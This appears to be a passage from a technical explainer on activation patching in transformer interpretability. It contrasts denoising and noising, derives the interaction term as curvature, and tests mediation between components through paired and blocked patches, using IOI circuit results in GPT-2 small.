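Now let $x$ be the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted prompt, $M$ the output of one attention head and $Y$ the logit difference. Each of the four outcomes then comes from one model run. The numbers are again invented and describe an IOI prompt corrupted with three unrelated names.

| Run | Prompt | Head's output | Symbol | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
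| Clean | clean | clean | $Y(x)$ | 3.5 |
| Noising | clean | corrupted | $Y(x, M(x'))$ | 2.0 |
| Denoising | corrupted | clean | $Y(x', M(x))$ | 0.5 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | $Y(x')$ | 0.0 |

Denoising compares the third run with the fourth. This is the effect of the head's clean output while the rest of the model sees the corrupted prompt, which is the pure indirect effect:

$$\text{PIE} = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x') = 0.5 - 0 = 0.5$$

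Noising compares the first run with the second, and so measures the natural indirect effect in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' sense:

$$\text{NIE} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x')) = 3.5 - 2.0 = 1.5$$

(The sign is the reverse of the noising patch effect, so that a helpful head gets a positive score both ways.) As a share of the total effect, the head is responsible for 14% of the behaviour by one measure and 43% by the other. Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the interaction:

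$$\text{INT} = Y(x) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x') = 3.5 - 0.5 - 2.0 + 0 = 1.0$$

So NIE = PIE + INT by definition. One more quantity completes the account. The pure direct effect is what the change of prompt does while the head keeps its corrupted output:

$$\text{PDE} = Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x') = 2.0 - 0 = 2.0$$

The total effect is PIE + PDE + INT, or 0.5 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.5, because the terms for the intermediate runs cancel in the sum.

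PIE is the effect through the head when everything that bypasses it stays corrupted, and PDE is the effect around the head when the head stays corrupted. INT appears only when both routes change together, so it belongs to neither, but a noising score includes all of it in the head's effect.

Pearl's equations include the interaction implicitly, without a separate term for it. He proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect of a change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In the drug example, the reverse change is taking the drug away while the aspirin stays at its higher level. This lowers the outcome by 7 points, so the total effect is 1 − (−7) = 8. Pearl called these relationships strange and showed that they become ordinary addition in linear models. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) attributes the need for a reverse change to interaction, citing later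 work by VanderWeele.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how denoising and noising give different results, and their examples can be restated in these terms. Let $A$ be the patched component and $B$ the rest of the model, each equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Output | PIE (denoise $A$) | NIE (noise $A$) | PDE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ AND $B$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
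| $A$ OR $B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $A$ + $B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A positive interaction means the component matters more when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and a negative one means it matters less.

### Why every component has a bypass

An interaction can occur only if the input affects the output both through the mediator and around it. If the entire effect went through the mediator, PIE, NIE and the total effect would be equal, and a patching result would have only one interpretation.

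In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around every component. A head's bypass is the stream from earlier layers plus the outputs of the other heads in its layer. An MLP layer's bypass is the stream it reads, which also continues past it unchanged. The open Pythia models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so a head's bypass in those models also includes the MLP's output.

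The only patch without a bypass replaces the whole residual stream at every token position. This patch scores 1 at any depth, and denoising and noising agree perfectly, but only because it replaces all the input to the later layers.

### Interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a formula for the size of the interaction. Suppose that switching from the corrupted prompt to the clean one moves the component's output by a vector $\delta_M$ and its bypass by a vector $\delta_B$. Let $\Psi$ be the function that the rest of the network computes, from the residual stream just after the component to the logit difference. If $z'$ is the value of the stream in the corrupted run, the four runs correspond to four points:

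- corrupted: $\Psi(z')$
- denoising: $\Psi(z' + \delta_M)$
- noising: $\Psi(z' + \delta_B)$
- clean: $\Psi(z' + \delta_M + \delta_B)$

These points are the corners of a parallelogram. PIE is the change in $\Psi$ along one side of it, and NIE is the change along the opposite side. Both sides have the same direction and length, so the two scores can differ only if the slope of $\Psi$ in the direction $\delta_M$ changes on the way across, in the direction $\delta_B$. The change of a slope is a second derivative. Adding it up over the parallelogram gives

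$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \, \bar{H} \, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$ (its Hessian), averaged over the parallelogram. The interaction is thus a product of how far the component moves, how far its bypass moves, and how sharply the downstream function bends in those two directions.

This is easy to check when the stream holds a single number. Suppose $\Psi(z) = z^2$, the stream starts at $z' = 0$, the component moves by 2, and the bypass moves by 3. Denoising gives $2^2 - 0 = 4$, while noising gives $5^2 - 3^2 = 16$. The difference of 12 matches the formula, because the second derivative of $z^2$ is 2 everywhere and 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. If $\Psi(z)$ were $5z$, both scores would be 10.

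The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass doesn't respond to the change of prompt. It is also zero if the effects of moving the two add up within the parallelogram, which always happens when $\Psi$ is affine (linear plus a constant) there. These conditions make the interaction zero even if $\Psi$ has kinks, but the formula requires $\Psi$ to be smooth. The proof covers the usual parts of a transformer, including softmax, layer normalisation and the activation functions that newer models use.

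None of those parts is affine over long distances, but any smooth function is close to affine over short ones. Halving both movements roughly halves PIE and roughly quarters INT, so a prompt pair that produces smaller movements should give denoising and noising scores that agree more closely.

A nonlinear metric can also create an interaction. Suppose a component and its bypass each add 2 to the log-odds of the right answer, starting from −4. The probability of the right answer rises from 1.8% to 11.9% if only one of them changes and to 50% if both do, so the denoising score is about 10 percentage points and the noising score about 38. In log-odds, the two effects don't interact and both scores are 2, so the whole gap comes from the conversion to probabilities.

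### How far the two rankings diverge

Most studies use patch effects to rank components, so it matters whether NIE and PIE put them in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. On subject-verb agreement, where a model has to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are", the correlation was as high as 0.996. On IOI in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15, so neither ranking was a good predictor of the other.

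They studied GPT-2 small on IOI in the most detail, with 1,000 prompt pairs. Each corrupted prompt used the same template as its clean partner but new, unrelated names. The table gives the mean effects in logits for ten heads of the circuit, and their ranks among all 144 heads.

| Head | Class | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
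| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 0.794 | 0.991 | 8 | 3 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |
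| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |

Head 9.9 is a name mover, a head that writes the answer. Restoring its clean output in a corrupted run adds 2.575 logits, the most of any head. Corrupting its output in a clean run removes only 0.294 logits, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. Head 9.6, also a name mover, ranks second by PIE, but noising gives it a negative score, which suggests that the model would do better without it. A researcher who ran only the noising experiment could easily mistake it for a head that works against the right answer.

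Head 8.6 shows the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom by PIE but first by NIE. It steers the name movers away from "John". Neither "John" nor "Mary" appears in the corrupted prompt, so the restored signal has nothing to act on and denoising shows no effect. The circuit's nine induction, duplicate token and previous token heads feed the same signal and have the same problem. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, the number of heads in the circuit, while denoising ranks only head 5.5 that high.

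The last two rows agree in both directions. The curvature result may explain this for 11.10, since only one MLP layer and the final rescaling come after the last layer's heads, leaving $\Psi$ with few sources of curvature. The circuit's other two heads in that layer, 11.2 and 11.9, also have tiny interactions of 0.002 and 0.015.

These are averages, and the effects vary a lot between prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across pairs is larger than its mean.

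The results also depend on the prompt pair. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping names symmetrically instead of using three unrelated ones, INT dropped sharply and the two rankings nearly matched. However, noising then left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including 5.5, which had ranked second. Which heads drop out probably depends on which names the swap changes, since Zhang and Nanda detected 5.5 by denoising when they replaced only the second "John".

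Interactions are much rarer in hand-built networks. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the model's mechanism in advance. Of 129 compiled programs, 99 showed almost no INT, probably because Tracr stores each of a program's variables in its own directions of the residual stream and leaves out layer normalisation. A patching method can therefore look more trustworthy on compiled models than it will be on trained ones.

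### Why the effects nearly added up in 2020

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, using the ratio of two continuations' probabilities as their metric. After "The nurse said that", the model assigned 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To measure a component's indirect effect, they kept the "nurse" prompt and set the component to the value it had in the "man" run.

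The attention-head experiments used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring". The intervention changed "she" to "he", and the mediator was a head's attention from that last word to the rest of the sentence. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads showed that the effect was concentrated in the middle layers. Ten heads together had as large an effect as all 144, and the first six the search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

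They found that the total effect was approximately the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they called surprising for a nonlinear model. Their indirect effect is PIE and their direct effect is PDE, so INT is the difference between the total and that sum, and it must have been small. The heads also hardly interacted with one another. The sum of the effects of patching them separately differed by 0.7% to 11.3% from the effect of patching them all at once.

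The curvature result makes it less surprising that the effects added up. Swapping one pronoun for another is a small change to the input, and in these sentences it raised GPT-2 small's ratio by only 25% on average, compared with a more than hundredfold increase for the sentences about professions. Over such small changes, a nonlinear function can behave almost like an affine one. The additivity therefore depends as much on those prompt pairs as on GPT-2, and it doesn't carry over to IOI prompts with three unrelated names.

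### Remove the interaction or report it

There are good reasons to want INT removed. People use patching to say what a component does, and a score that depends on the state of the rest of the model isn't a property of that component. Such a score can also mislead in both directions, as heads 9.9 and 8.6 show. Anyone who plans to edit a component based on its score would want a score that doesn't change with the context.

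Denoising is the simplest way to remove INT, because it measures PIE, which excludes INT by definition. But PIE missed eight of the nine early heads in the IOI circuit, even though the name movers depend on those heads to pick the right name. PIE is cleaner only in that it describes the component in one fixed context, the corrupted prompt, where the early heads do nothing.

Another option is to choose prompt pairs that differ less, which shrinks the interaction but also means that fewer components respond at all. A third option is to patch larger units, such as whole groups of heads. This absorbs the interactions inside each group, but the group still has a bypass, and the researcher has to decide which heads belong together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations of components is guaranteed to control for INT. With 144 heads, there are $2^{144}$ combinations,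 or about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

They argue for measuring and reporting INT instead, following Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who objected in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* to epidemiologists treating the same quantity as a statistical nuisance. One of Ikram and VanderWeele's examples is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and in each group one male turns female. The males are the cause, the female is the mediator, and the offspring are the outcome. Males alone produce no offspring, so there is no direct effect. A female alone also produces none, so there is no pure indirect effect. The entire effect is interaction, so a biologist who excluded it would find that males have no effect on reproduction.

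Their medical example compares reversible and permanent damage. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but only while the reflux continues, because otherwise the tissue recovers. High radiation exposure can permanently damage the gonads, causing infertility that persists after the exposure ends. The first effect is an interaction and the second is a pure indirect effect. The difference matters to a doctor because stopping the cause helps only in the first case.

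In GPT-2 small, the sign of INT matches the heads' known roles. The name movers have negative values, meaning that other parts of the model compensate for them. The heads that detect the repeated name and pass it on have positive values and a PIE near zero, meaning that they are useful only when the rest of the circuit has suitable input. A large INT indicates that a heatmap score is specific to one combination of component and prompt. Computing INT takes only one extra patched run for each component and prompt pair.

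But INT doesn't identify which other component is responsible. The negative name movers also have positive INT, but unlike the induction heads, they have it because they harm performance and the rest of the model offsets part of that harm in the clean run. Separating the two classes required PIE, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues could confirm the interpretation only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by disabling whole groups of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues doubt that interaction values would be as easy to interpret in a model whose functions are spread over many components. Reporting both PIE and NIE still seems better, because readers can then compute INT and see whether the two directions disagree. Finding out which components interact requires patching more than one at a time.

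## Patching two components in sequence to test for mediation

In the IOI circuit, induction head 5.5 is thought to work by sending a signal to S-inhibition head 8.6. Patching either head alone can't confirm this. The natural next step is to patch both in the same run and compare the result with those of the single patches, but the obvious interpretation of that comparison is wrong.

### The joint effect and the excess

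Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, call this experiment "paired sequential patching". They want to build a graph of the model in which an edge from an earlier component $u$ to a later component $v$ means that $u$ acts through $v$. They start with the three runs of ordinary denoising, which give the patch effect $E_u$. Their metric is the logit of the correct answer. In a fourth run, on the corrupted prompt, they again set $u$ to its clean value and then overwrite $v$ with its own stored clean value. The change in this logit from the unpatched corrupted run is the joint effect $E_{u,v}$.

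The excess is what the second patch adds to the first:

$$\text{excess} = E_{u,v} - E_u$$

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri average the excess over prompts and use this average as the edge weight. They interpret a large positive weight as a sign that $v$ mediates part of $u$'s effect.

The problem is in the fourth run. In the third run, $v$ recomputes its output from all its inputs, including the restored output of $u$. The fourth run replaces that output with the stored value, so whatever $u$ contributed to it doesn't reach later components. The stored value also comes from a run in which all of $v$'s inputs were clean. The excess therefore compares $v$'s output when only $u$ is restored with its output on an entirely clean prompt, and any difference must come from inputs other than $u$.

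The word "sequential" is also slightly misleading, because both patches go into the same run. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) call this the parallel mode in *pyvene*, a software library for interventions. Their serial mode takes the altered value of a later component from one run and patches it into another, which is the idea behind path patching.

### A linear model with a known answer

An invented model, small enough to work out by hand, shows what the excess measures. Let

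$$v = 1.5u + w, \qquad Y = u + 2v$$

where $Y$ is the output and $w$ stands for everything that $v$ reads apart from $u$. All four quantities are 0 on the corrupted prompt. On the clean prompt $u$ and $w$ each rise to 1, so $v$ is 2.5 and $Y$ is 6.

| Run | $u$ | $w$ | $v$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $u$ patched | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| $v$ patched | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
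| Both patched | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 6 |

So $E_u = 4$, $E_v = 5$ and $E_{u,v} = 6$. In the equations, $u$ contributes 1 directly and 2 × 1.5 = 3 through $v$, so a correct measure of mediation should give 3.

The excess is 6 − 4 = 2. This is the part of $v$'s effect that comes from $w$, and it does not depend on $u$. If we cut the connection between $u$ and $v$, so that $v = w$, then $E_u = 1$, $E_v = 2$ and $E_{u,v} = 3$, and the excess is still 2.

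The opposite case is a perfect relay, where $v$ reads only $u$ and the output reads only $v$. With $v = 1.5u$ and $Y = 2v$, all three effects equal 3. The excess is zero even though the whole effect of $u$ goes through $v$. Casadei, Mullapudi and colleagues (2025) state in *Scaling Causal Mediation for Complex Systems* that mediators in series all have the same indirect effect. Patching the second mediator after the first therefore can't add anything.

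Two other combinations of the same three numbers are more useful. The first is the overlap, the part that the two single effects count twice:

$$\text{overlap} = E_u + E_v - E_{u,v} = 4 + 5 - 6 = 3$$

This correctly gives the effect of $u$ through $v$. The second quantity, $E_{u,v} - E_v = 1$, is $u$'s direct effect, because when $v$ is patched to a fixed value, $u$ can affect the output only through paths that bypass $v$.

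Mediation research outside machine learning has a precise version of this split. *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (Kundu, Chen and Song, 2026) divides the total effect of an exposure with two ordered mediators into effects along four paths. In its running example, the exposure is a toxin that reaches a child before birth, the mediators are birth weight and then a blood marker in adolescence, and the outcome is body mass. The effect can bypass both mediators or pass through only the first, only the second, or both in order. In the linear model above, these four effects are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The excess is the effect through only the second mediator, and the overlap is the effect through both.

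Their formula for the fourth path contains the term

$$M_2(s, M_1(s'))$$

With $s$ as the corrupted prompt and $s'$ as the clean one, this is the value that the second mediator takes on the corrupted prompt when the first has its clean value. In the linear model it is 1.5, between the corrupted value of $v$ (0) and the clean value (2.5). The joint patch never uses this value. A researcher can still recover the effect by subtraction in a linear model, but this isn't guaranteed to work in a nonlinear one.

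### Where the overlap misleads

Overlap indicates mediation in the linear model because two components' effects can overlap there only if one feeds the other. In a nonlinear model, the joint effect of two unconnected components can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. The table compares a relay with three arrangements in which neither $u$ nor $v$ feeds the other. Every component is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. For noising, the table reports the drop in output, so a helpful component has a positive effect under both noising and denoising.

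| Structure | Denoise $u$, $v$, both | Overlap | Noise $u$, $v$, both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay ($u$ feeds $v$, $v$ feeds the output) | 1, 1, 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | +1 |
| $u$ OR $v$ | 1, 1, 1 | +1 | 0, 0, 1 | −1 |
| $u$ AND $v$ | 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 1, 1, 1 | +1 |
| $u$ + $v$ | 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 |

Under denoising, the relay and the OR gate give the same results in all three measurements, so no formula based on those measurements can distinguish them. The same is true of the relay and the AND gate under noising. A researcher therefore needs both denoising and noising to separate the four cases. The overlap is also symmetric in $u$ and $v$, so any conclusion about which one feeds the other has to come from their order in the network.

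An experiment posted on a forum by a newcomer to the field shows how easily an AND gate can be mistaken for a chain. The model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, had to name the one fruit in a list of four that a sentence had not yet mentioned. Patching in the clean output of head 4 in layer 12 recovered 17.2% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Patching head 9 in the same layer also recovered 17.2%, and patching both recovered 74.8%. That is 57.6 percentage points more than either head alone, which on the mediation reading would make one head a strong mediator of the other. The post suggested that one head's output becomes the other's input, but heads in the same layer work in parallel, so neither can read the other's output there. The overlap, calculated as the sum of the two separate recoveries minus the joint recovery, is −40.4 points. This correctly rules out a simple relay and suggests that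 some later computation needs both heads' outputs together.

The name movers of the IOI circuit give an OR pattern under ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) disabled these heads and their backups in GPT-2 small and measured how far the logit difference fell from its intact value of 2.57. Disabling the three main name movers lowered it by only 0.28. Disabling all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, while the effects of disabling each head alone added up to 0.67, an overlap of −0.63. For a random set of the same size, the effects were roughly additive.

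*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* tested the gate patterns on single connections in GPT-2 small. It labelled a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising found it, an OR gate if only denoising found it, and a sum if both did. It then removed one or two connections into the same component, measured the change in the model's output distribution, and repeated this 30 times per component. In AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. In OR gates, removing one did little. In sums, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The small effect of a single removal in OR gates follows partly from the labels, which already depend on what noising finds, but the labels don't determine the effect of the second removal. The gates were also consistent with the known circuit, since AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions,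 while OR gates joined heads with the same function.

Researchers who test only one direction can therefore mislabel how two components interact. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, disabled attention heads and selected parts of the MLP layers, first separately and then together. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.806 less than the sum of the separate effects (a 23.7% shortfall). The study attributes this shortfall to redundancy between heads and MLPs. But in the table, a shortfall under noising comes from a relay or an AND gate, while two components that can replace each other produce a joint effect larger than the sum. Heads that feed the MLPs would explain the result at least as well. The study does caution that the finding rests on a single unreplicated measurement.

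### Holding the later component still

A blocked patch tests mediation more directly. The researcher patches $u$ but holds $v$ at the value it had before the patch on $u$, so that $v$ can't respond. Under denoising, this means restoring $u$ while $v$ keeps its corrupted value. Any effect that remains has reached the output around $v$, and the rest of $E_u$ must have gone through it:

$$\text{effect through } v = E_u - E_u^{\text{blocked}}$$

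In the linear model, $v$ stays at 0 and $Y$ rises only to 1, so the effect through $v$ is 4 − 1 = 3. With the connection cut, $E_u$ is 1 with or without the block, and the effect through $v$ is 0. With either denoising or noising, the blocked patch also correctly gives 1 for the relay and 0 for the other three structures in the sign table. It takes one extra run and doesn't need the donor value of $v$.

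The blocked patch also explains why the overlap behaves as it does. Let $\text{INT}_{u,v}$ be the amount by which $u$'s direct effect grows when $v$ moves from its corrupted value to its clean one. Rearranging the definitions gives

$$\text{overlap (denoising)} = \text{effect through } v - \text{INT}_{u,v}$$
$$\text{overlap (noising)} = \text{effect through } v + \text{INT}_{u,v}$$

A relay has mediation and no interaction, so both overlaps are positive, whereas the two gates have interaction and no mediation, so their overlaps have opposite signs. If $u$ and $v$ were the only things that differed between the prompts, two positive overlaps would prove a connection. In a real transformer, other activations differ too. The denoising overlap contains the interaction on the corrupted prompt, and the noising overlap contains the interaction on the clean prompt. These interactions can have different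 signs, in which case an unconnected pair can also produce two positive overlaps. Running the blocked patch avoids having to infer a connection from the signs of the overlaps.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that patching single components can't distinguish. In one, $A$ affects the output through $B$. In the other, $A$ affects the output directly, while $B$ takes input from $A$ and strengthens or weakens $A$'s signal. They recommend path patching to distinguish the two, but blocking $B$ also works, because it removes the effect of $A$ in the first circuit and leaves its direct effect in the second.

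Researchers who study factual recall have used blocked patches since 2022. Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, using a method that *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) calls "severed causal tracing". *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the experiment on GPT-J with 501 facts. It restored one hidden state at a time at the last token of the subject, while freezing either the MLP or the attention layers at that token in their corrupted state. Freezing the MLPs removed a large part of the effect of restoring the hidden state, so the MLPs are likely mediators.

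Patching attention outputs on their own had a strong effect at the last subject token in GPT-J's earliest layers, but the blocked runs suggested that attention there is not an important mediator of the fact itself. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* proposes that the early attention layers help the model recognise a name that spans several tokens. A single patch can't separate this step from retrieving the fact, since changing either one changes the answer.

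A blocked patch cuts every route through $v$, including routes on which other components lie between $u$ and $v$, so a positive result doesn't show that $v$ takes input directly from $u$. A null result is weak evidence against mediation by $v$ if $u$ can send the same signal through several components. For example, blocking one of the four S-inhibition heads leaves three others that can carry the signal about the repeated name. Freezing a whole group at once, as the studies of factual recall did with the MLP layers, reduces this problem. The frozen value can also be inconsistent with the restored one, and the mismatch may affect later components.

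### The screened test on GPT-2 small

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri tried paired patching on GPT-2 small with IOI prompts. Each node is the residual stream at one layer and one token position, rather than a head or MLP layer. This gives 120 nodes and 7,140 ordered pairs. Patching every pair on every prompt takes too much compute, so they did not build the full pairwise graph. Instead, they used measures that need less compute to pick candidates and patched only those.

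Both measures use the effects of patching one node at a time. Co-influence is the correlation between two nodes' effects across prompts. Partial correlation removes the part of that correlation that the other nodes can explain. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri ranked the pairs by each measure on half of the prompts, then tested 50 pairs from each ranking on the other half. As controls, they tested 50 random pairs and 50 pairs that ranked low on co-influence.

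| Group of 50 pairs | Influence of $u$ on $v$ | Pairs with significant influence | Output-level mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top by co-influence | 0.373 ± 0.059 | 50 | 0.018 ± 0.027 |
| Top by partial correlation | 0.305 ± 0.187 | 45 | 0.053 ± 0.178 |
| Random | 0.122 ± 0.253 | 29 | 0.073 ± 0.716 |
| Low co-influence | 0.102 ± 0.153 | 33 | 0.112 ± 0.454 |

The influence score measures how patching $u$ changes the activation at $v$. It is about three times as high for the top pairs as for the controls, so the screens find pairs in which the first node affects the second.

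The last column is harder to interpret. The best candidates have the lowest scores, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean weak mediation. The score is $R(\{u,v\}) - R(\{v\})$, where $R$ is the recovery from patching the nodes in brackets. This differs from the excess that defines the edges of their graph, because it subtracts the effect of the later node instead of the earlier one. In the linear model, the equivalent quantity is $E_{u,v} - E_v$, the effect of $u$ that doesn't pass through $v$. It would be near zero if $v$ relayed all of $u$'s effect, but also if $u$ had no effect on the output, so the column can't confirm mediation or rule it out.

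The choice of nodes can also make the test uninformative. Suppose that both nodes are at the last token of the prompt, with $u$ at layer 9 and $v$ at layer 11. No later position can read from the last token, so all of $u$'s effect passes through the residual stream at that position. Patching $v$ replaces the entire stream there, so patching $u$ as well changes nothing. The output-level score is exactly zero, and a blocked patch would show that all of $u$'s effect goes through $v$. Both results follow from the architecture, so they hold for every prompt and every transformer of this design, trained or not, and don't identify a mechanism.

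The excess for such a pair is $E_v - E_u$, the growth in recovery between the two layers. That growth comes from information that heads bring in from other positions and from what the MLPs compute from it. Meng and colleagues point out that restoring the last vector at the last token always restores the output, so if $v$ is at the end of the network, $E_v$ is the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The excess is then largest for the $u$ with the smallest $E_u$.

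Many of the top pairs may be of this kind. In a smaller test with ten candidate pairs and ten prompts, all ten pairs had significant effects, and the strongest were in the last-token stream at layers 9 to 11. Neighbouring layers at one position hold nearly the same vector, so their patch effects should be correlated across prompts, and a screen based on correlation will tend to select them. For nodes at an earlier position the result is less automatic, because information from $u$ can reach later positions before the computation reaches $v$.

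The ordering of the nodes causes a separate problem for the controls. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri put one node before another if it is in an earlier layer, or in the same layer at an earlier token. This rule allows pairs in which $u$ can't affect $v$, because residual stream vectors at the same layer don't influence each other, and information in GPT-2 never moves from a later token to an earlier one. With 12 layers and 10 positions, only 3,630 of the 7,140 pairs (51%) have a path from $u$ to $v$. If the random group came from all the ordered pairs, about half of it could not have shown any influence, which would fit the 29 significant results out of 50. A fairer control would draw random pairs only from those with a path, and would match them to the top pairs by position and distance in layers.

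Attention heads and MLP layers are better nodes for testing mediation. Each contributes only part of the residual stream, so information can bypass it, and the result can count for or against mediation.

### Pairwise interactions in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured joint effects between individual heads of the IOI circuit. They used noising on the same 1,000 prompt pairs as for single heads. For two heads $A$ and $B$, they define the cross-interaction as the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

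$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = \text{NIE}(\{A,B\}) - \text{NIE}(A) - \text{NIE}(B)$$

xINT is the overlap under noising with the opposite sign. A negative xINT means that each head matters less once the other is corrupted, and a positive xINT means that it matters more.

The table shows xINT between the four S-inhibition heads and eight other heads, in logits, along with the effect of corrupting each of the eight alone.

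| Head | Class | Effect alone | with 7.3 | with 7.9 | with 8.6 | with 8.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 | −0.067 | −0.240 | −0.503 | −0.203 |
| 6.9 | Induction | 0.443 | −0.025 | −0.131 | −0.295 | −0.069 |
| 5.8 | Induction | 0.106 | −0.046 | −0.072 | −0.087 | −0.018 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.544 | −0.064 | −0.099 | −0.167 | −0.116 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.451 | −0.037 | −0.127 | −0.252 | −0.079 |
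| 2.2 | Previous token | 0.059 | −0.004 | −0.012 | −0.031 | −0.013 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | +0.173 | +0.366 | +0.630 | +0.447 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.828 | +0.112 | +0.249 | +0.420 | +0.220 |

All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with an induction, duplicate token or previous token head have negative values, from −0.004 to −0.503. The pair from the start of this section, 5.5 and 8.6, has the most negative value. Corrupting 5.5 causes a loss of 1.082 logits in an otherwise clean run, but only 0.579 if 8.6 is already corrupted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to serial dependency, in which the S-inhibition heads rely on information from the earlier heads.

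That explanation fits the known circuit, but the signs alone don't establish it, because an AND gate gives the same sign under noising. Denoising, which would normally distinguish the two, is unlikely to help with these prompts. Restoring 5.5 or 8.6 alone has almost no effect when neither "Mary" nor "John" is in the prompt, and restoring both would probably do little more. A blocked patch on the clean prompt could distinguish them by corrupting 5.5, holding 8.6 at its clean value, and measuring how much of the 1.082 loss remains. If 5.5 works mainly through 8.6, most of the loss should disappear.

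The four overlaps of head 5.5 add up to 1.013, close to its whole effect of 1.082, so it almost works to treat each overlap as the share of the effect that goes through one particular S-inhibition head. The overlaps of head 5.8 can't all be separate shares, because they add up to 0.223, more than twice its effect of 0.106. Interactions among three or more heads, which a table of pairs leaves out, must account for part of the difference.

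The negative name movers show the opposite sign. All eight of their pairs with S-inhibition heads have a positive xINT, from 0.112 to 0.630. Under noising, two interchangeable components would also give a positive xINT, but the heads in these pairs push the answer in opposite directions. The sign table is based on the assumption that both components help. A small linear model without that assumption explains the positive sign. Let $v = u$ and $Y = 3u - v$, so that $u$ helps on balance but also drives a harmful component. The effect of $u$ through $v$ is −1, and the overlap is −1 under both noising and denoising. A simple relay therefore gives a positive xINT when the later component is harmful.

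The measurements fit this account. Corrupting 8.6 halves the harm that each negative name mover does, from −1.25 to −0.62 for 10.7 and from −0.83 to −0.41 for 11.10. These heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, so a signal that steers attention away from "John" would also make them suppress "Mary" more. The pairwise measurements also reveal a difference that the interaction scores of single heads could not. Induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT with the rest of the model, but their cross-interactions with the same S-inhibition heads have opposite signs.

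The terms for these patterns vary more than the numbers do. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) splits the interactions of ten IOI heads into synergy and redundancy, and finds the strongest synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads, at 0.383 against a redundancy of 0.003. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data, the joint effect of such pairs is smaller than the sum of their single effects, which *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* would call redundancy. To compare such results, a reader needs the single and joint effects, and the direction of patching, more than the label.

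Mediation and redundancy can also occur in the same pair. Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small on the year task, where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt. Hanna and colleagues mapped this circuit in 2023 and described the first four MLP layers as a chain in which each layer relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. A pure chain should give a negative xINT for every connected pair. The values below come from replacing each MLP's output with its average over corrupted prompts.

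| Pair | xINT |
|---|---|
| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | −0.286 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | −0.391 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | −0.361 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | +0.216 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | −0.039 |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | +0.134 |

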